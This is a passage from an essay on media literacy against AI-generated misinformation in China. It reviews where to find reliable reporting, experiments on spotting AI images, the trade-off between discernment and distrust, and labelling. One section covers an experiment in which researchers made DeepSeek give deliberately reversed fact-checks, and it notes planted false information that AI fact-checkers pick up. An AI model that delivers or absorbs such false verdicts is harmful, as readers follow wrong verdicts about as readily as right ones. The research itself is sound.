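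An AI label shows how a picture was made, but not whether the report it illustrates is true. Most fakes are made without AI, as the misquoted *New York Times* letter of 2016 was. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. That share depends on what Full Fact chooses to check, and it could be quite different on Chinese platforms. Even so, a reader who asked only "Is this AI?" would have missed about three-quarters of the false claims in Full Fact's work.

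People can also mistake real videos for AI-generated ones. In another of the police cases, a man in Yangzhou claimed that a company's official video of a car drifting was AI-generated, but police said it was real. The writers at tibetol.cn worry that, as real and fake images become harder to tell apart, people who spread falsehoods will use the uncertainty to escape blame, and the public will stop believing any visual evidence. Teaching people to suspect every striking video could hasten that loss of trust.

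The Yangzhou case deserves some caution too. Police said the man had also invented a story about a self-driving vehicle hitting a sanitation worker, but Xinhua reports their conclusions without the evidence. The police were running a campaign to protect businesses from rumors. They may well be right, but a company would want to suppress that story even if it were true.

### Where to look for confirmation

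All three cases depend on finding an independent person with relevant knowledge. Of Fang's writing, his 2024 essay on quality journalism in China comes closest to showing where such people work. The essay doesn't mention AI, and its nearest reference is a remark about "algorithmic filtering". Fang wrote it to argue that Chinese journalism had scattered and survived, so using it as a guide to choosing sources adapts it to a different purpose.

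Fang calls the state-owned press a "bulletproof cage". Its reporters have press cards, which get them interviews, and a publishing license, which gives them some protection. In return they accept limits. They can publish investigations of companies or local problems, but not direct challenges to the central government. CCTV's exposé of GEO fits this pattern, since its targets were private companies. Besides *The Beijing News*, Fang credits *Caixin*, *Sanlian Life Weekly*, The Paper, *Southern Reviews* and *Renwu* with notable work in 2024. These would be sensible places to look for reporting on a dubious gadget or a food scare.

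The reporting that most impressed Fang in 2024 came from Positive Connections (正面连接), a small independent team founded by veterans of *Southern Weekly*, *GQ China* and similar publications. It spent five months on a 19,000-character story about the sexual exploitation of an 11-year-old girl. The team has no license for original reporting, so it avoids hard news and openly political subjects. Fang suggests that regulators may see it as one *zimeiti* account among millions. Readers scrolling through a feed could easily mistake it for one too, especially now that a marketing account can use AI to produce 19,000 fluent characters in minutes. Five months of interviews are much harder to fake, so named reporters, a traceable work history and details that other people can confirm are better signs of quality than length or polish.

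For the most sensitive events, Fang points to anonymous writers inside China and to publications abroad, such as the Substack newsletter Women我们 and the Instagram account Citizen Daily. These sources are the hardest to verify. An anonymous author may have good reasons to hide and still be wrong, and a forger would hide too. Fang notes that most of the anonymous writers who covered the Zhuhai attack had professional training, but readers cannot easily confirm this. They can check whether an account has been right before and whether other people who were at the scene describe the same things.

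Even people who admire good reporting pass on rumors about it. After *The Beijing News* published its cooking oil investigation, a story spread that its author, Han Futao, had disappeared, when he was still working at the paper.

Fang's reference list also shows where to look for deleted articles. For five of the pieces he discusses, including "The Vaccine King" and the Bilibili user's work on the oil tanker, he links to copies on China Digital Times, a US-based site that preserves censored Chinese writing. Readers in mainland China need a VPN to open these copies.

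## Whether such teaching works against AI-generated content

The experiments tested short lessons written by other people, not Fang's courses, so they show only how well this kind of teaching can work. Students have plenty of room to improve. Early in 2025 Wang Chenyao (王辰瑶), a journalism professor at Nanjing University, showed a first-year class five pictures and told them that only one was true. According to Wang and Feng Li, two of the eight groups of students correctly chose an announcement that the actor Daniel Wu would sell online English lessons. The others chose fakes that fact-checkers had already exposed, including the child in the rubble in Tibet. Eight groups guessing at random would average 1.6 correct answers, so the class did about as well as chance.

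### Discernment and distrust

Suppose that before a lesson, people believe 70% of the true items they see and 50% of the false ones. After it, they believe 50% of the true items and 30% of the false ones. The lesson has made them more distrustful of both, but their discernment, or how much more they believe true items than false ones, is still 20 points. A researcher who asked only about false items would report a success, because belief in them fell by 20 points.

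The lesson may even have done harm. In a feed with 90 true items and 10 false ones, these people would have made 32 mistakes before it (doubting 27 true items and believing five false ones) and 48 after it.

In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, a media literacy lesson made American adults more skeptical of both inaccurate and accurate cancer news.

### Tips for spotting AI images

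In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) randomly assigned 1,012 American adults to three groups. One group read specific tips on spotting AI images by garbled text, a sharp foreground against a blurry background, and odd details such as extra fingers. Another read general tips adapted from Facebook's advice, which were to be skeptical, notice how the information makes you feel, and check whether images are authentic. The third group read nothing. Everyone then rated 20 true headlines with real photographs and 20 false headlines with AI-generated images, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

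| | Average belief in true headlines | Average belief in false headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 4.90 | 4.35 | 0.55 |
| General tips | 4.42 | 3.84 | 0.58 |
| Specific tips | 4.40 | 3.62 | 0.78 |

The general tips lowered belief in both true and false headlines by about half a point and hardly changed the gap between them. The specific tips widened that gap by about a quarter of a point, a small improvement, but lowered belief in true headlines just as much as the general tips did.

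The general tips included noticing one's own emotions, the habit Caulfield puts first. The result seems poor for that habit, but the headlines came without sources, so participants who noticed a strong reaction had little to investigate. The specific tips were also at a disadvantage, because only half of the AI images had any of the flaws they described. The researchers warn that such tips may quickly become obsolete, and some image generators could already produce readable text.

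Even the group without tips rated the true headlines slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Teachers may therefore achieve more by helping people accept accurate news than by making them more skeptical. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, a study in 27 European countries, cites a recent meta-analysis with findings that also suggest this.

The format of a lesson also matters. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five lesson formats against no lesson, with 1,200 American participants. Participants then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated. Those without a lesson recognized 61% of the AI images. Written tips raised this to 69%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74%. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators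 work made no significant difference.

According to the paper's abstract, the lessons achieved this "while maintaining trust in real images", but the data do not establish this. People who saw the illustrated tips recognized 80% of the real photographs, against 84% in the group without a lesson, and the statistical test was compatible with anything from a slight gain to a nine-point loss. If these averages are right, discernment between real and AI images rose by nine points, compared with the 13-point gain that the abstract reports for AI images alone. Two weeks later, the illustrated-tips group was still about five points better at spotting AI images, but with 764 people left in the study, this difference could have been due to chance.

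A longer lesson had a different effect, mainly improving recognition of real photographs. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 analysts who worked for the US government judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class from an expert, and judged 40 more. Their accuracy rose nine points from 72% overall, and 14 points on real photographs. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, which the paper reviews, training on artificial faces improved detection by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by five. The analysts' class warned them not to rely on any single clue, which may have kept them from rejecting a real photograph because of one odd detail.

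With so few analysts, the true gain on real photographs could be anywhere from less than one point to almost 28 points. All of them took the class, so practice could explain part of the improvement, although Geissler and colleagues found that doing a similar task didn't by itself make people better at it. The analysts also had unlimited time for each image, unlike someone scrolling through a feed.

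### Evidence on checking sources

These lessons trained people to look for flaws in a picture. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), which reports three studies of synthetic video, advises teachers to explain that a lack of visible flaws doesn't prove a video is authentic. It also advises them to combine visual checks with checks of source and context. Fang's teaching is closer to the source and context checks, but there is less experimental evidence on these, and the results are mixed.

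Kamali and colleagues summarize two of the main studies. In 2020 Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's tips on false news improved Americans' ability to tell false news from mainstream news by 26.5%, but the effect faded. In 2024 Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to check a false story can make people believe it more. This could happen when several outlets repeat a false story, as they did with the fabricated DeepSeek apology, because a search may then return reports that seem to confirm it. The experiments with AI images didn't test whether tracing a story to its origin keeps people from being misled this way.

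Learning to recognize manipulation has a mixed record as well. In the online game Bad News, players pose as producers of fake news and learn their tricks. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game improved people's ability to tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

### What students do with what they know

Tang, Lau and Zhang (2026), in *How Students Evaluate Fake News and AI-Generated Content on Social Media*, interviewed six students from Hong Kong universities about five real and five fake items. None of the students studied journalism or media, and they received no lesson. The interviews show how habits like the ones Fang and others teach can go wrong, but six interviews are too few to show how common any habit is.

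The students readily explained who profits from fake news, mentioning clicks, views and advertising money, but they seldom checked anything. One said of fake news, "just swipe away". Tang and colleagues see this as a gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it. That seems too harsh when a student neither believes nor shares a post, since checking it takes time and the student loses nothing by ignoring it.

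Two of their shortcuts are more worrying. One student said synthesized videos in mainland China will have a label, but forgers can leave it off. Another watched only official media and took no *zimeiti* seriously, which would have meant dismissing "The Vaccine King". Looking for visual flaws helped the students with crude fakes, but a well-made fake cover of *Time* magazine made them much less sure of themselves.

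Confidence is a poor guide to skill. One of the six said they had never been misled and never would be. Among Geissler and colleagues' participants, the correlation between confidence and success at spotting AI images was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The group that practiced with feedback reported the highest confidence and spotted the fewest AI images, though neither difference from the untaught group was statistically significant. Teachers who only ask students whether they feel better prepared may therefore learn little about whether the course improved their skills.

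Surveys that relate literacy to judgment are more encouraging but can't show that teaching caused the difference. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) found that people with higher digital literacy were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but people with more schooling might do better on both the literacy and headline measures anyway. The researchers favor expanding existing courses over creating new ones for AI images. In an experiment by Mingxiao Sui (2026), participants read an AI-written news article without being told who wrote it. Those with higher media literacy processed it more deeply but tended to rate it as more credible. Sui worries that they trusted it too much, though a high rating is a mistake only if the article was poor.

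### When an AI does the checking

Social media users can now ask an AI whether a post is true. Yan Wenjie and Tan Xinyao (2026), in *当AI事实检查出错时*, tested how people's judgments change when the AI is wrong. In April 2025, 450 Chinese internet users each read four Weibo posts on health topics such as misshapen strawberries and radiation from Bluetooth headphones. They judged whether each post was true, read a fact-check by DeepSeek, and judged again. Two of the fact-checks were right. For the other two, the researchers had told DeepSeek to reverse its verdict while keeping the style, length and amount of evidence the same.

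Participants did no better than chance before reading the fact-checks. Correct fact-checks raised their accuracy from 49.8% to 82.3%, and wrong ones lowered it from 51.8% to 20.8%.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that people should ignore AI fact-checks. If the same figures held elsewhere, people who consulted an AI that was right nine times out of ten would judge about 76% of posts correctly, far more than they managed alone. The danger is greater when someone has planted false information for the AI to find, as in the Apollo-9 stunt, because readers seem to follow a wrong verdict about as readily as a right one.

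The participants couldn't look anything up, so the experiment didn't test whether lateral reading would have protected them. More than three-quarters had a university degree, and people with degrees may respond differently to political news. In Taiwan, the scholar Hung Chen-ling (洪貞玲) helped to run a 2024 survey on false information. Taiwan FactCheck Center reported a radio interview in which she said that heavy users of AI found it more trustworthy, which worried her.

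Every fact-check in Yan and Tan's experiment carried a notice that AI had written it. Some participants saw a highlighted notice at the end of the answer, and others saw gray text at the bottom of the page. Those who saw the highlighted notice were slightly less accurate (50.3% against 52.8%). When the AI wrongly called a true post false, the highlighted notice made people doubt the post even more. A more detailed notice, which advised readers to cross-check and beware of hallucinations, also increased doubt about true posts in that situation, but it helped people reject false posts that the AI had correctly identified. Yan and Tan suggest that a careful warning may make the system look more professional, but they had no data to test this. Because every group saw some notice, the experiment also can't show whether a notice is better than none.

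Labels on ordinary posts raise similar problems. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes research that found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabeled ones more credible, even after researchers have explained how the labeling works. That could make unlabeled fakes in China more convincing. Studies reviewed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that people rated both true and false headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated". But *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* reviewed 47 studies, and most of the 28 with usable results on credibility found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances.

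*AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement* found that among young TikTok users, labels on AI-generated videos raised the sense of risk and lowered trust more in those with higher AI literacy. Lower trust is an improvement only if the labeled videos deserved less trust.

### Who should do the checking

Even a lesson that works perfectly leaves readers to do the checking, and critics can reasonably object that the responsibility belongs to the companies that build generators, the platforms that spread their output, and governments. The News Literacy Project's quick check takes a minute or two, so someone who checked 100 posts a day would need between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. But a company that makes a generator can mark millions of images automatically.

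Lessons also miss many people. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, still supports media literacy but notes concerns that it is hard to scale up, depends on people choosing to learn, and can make them overconfident. Individuals also can't do some checks themselves. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, an AI-generated picture showed severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains, delaying 32 services, until it had inspected the bridge, which passengers could not have done even if they doubted the picture.

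The reply is that these institutions are often slow or have their own interests. Fang Zhongshi (方中士), a lecturer at Southern Taiwan University of Science and Technology, argues that citizens need media literacy because fact-checking centers can't keep up and governments have themselves produced fake news through schools and the media they controlled. Companies also have mixed motives. According to research cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), posts with AI labels can attract less engagement, which could discourage disclosure.

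This reply is a good reason to teach readers, but it doesn't excuse the companies. They can record where an image came from far more easily than readers can work it out, and China's labeling rules already require them to. Readers most need their own judgment when the institution checking a claim is also its subject, as when a local government denies an outbreak.

Fang Kecheng is not known to have addressed this objection. In 2022 he complained that Chinese platforms did little for independent fact-checkers, which suggests he expects platforms to do part of the work, though he was talking about COVID-19 rumors rather than AI.
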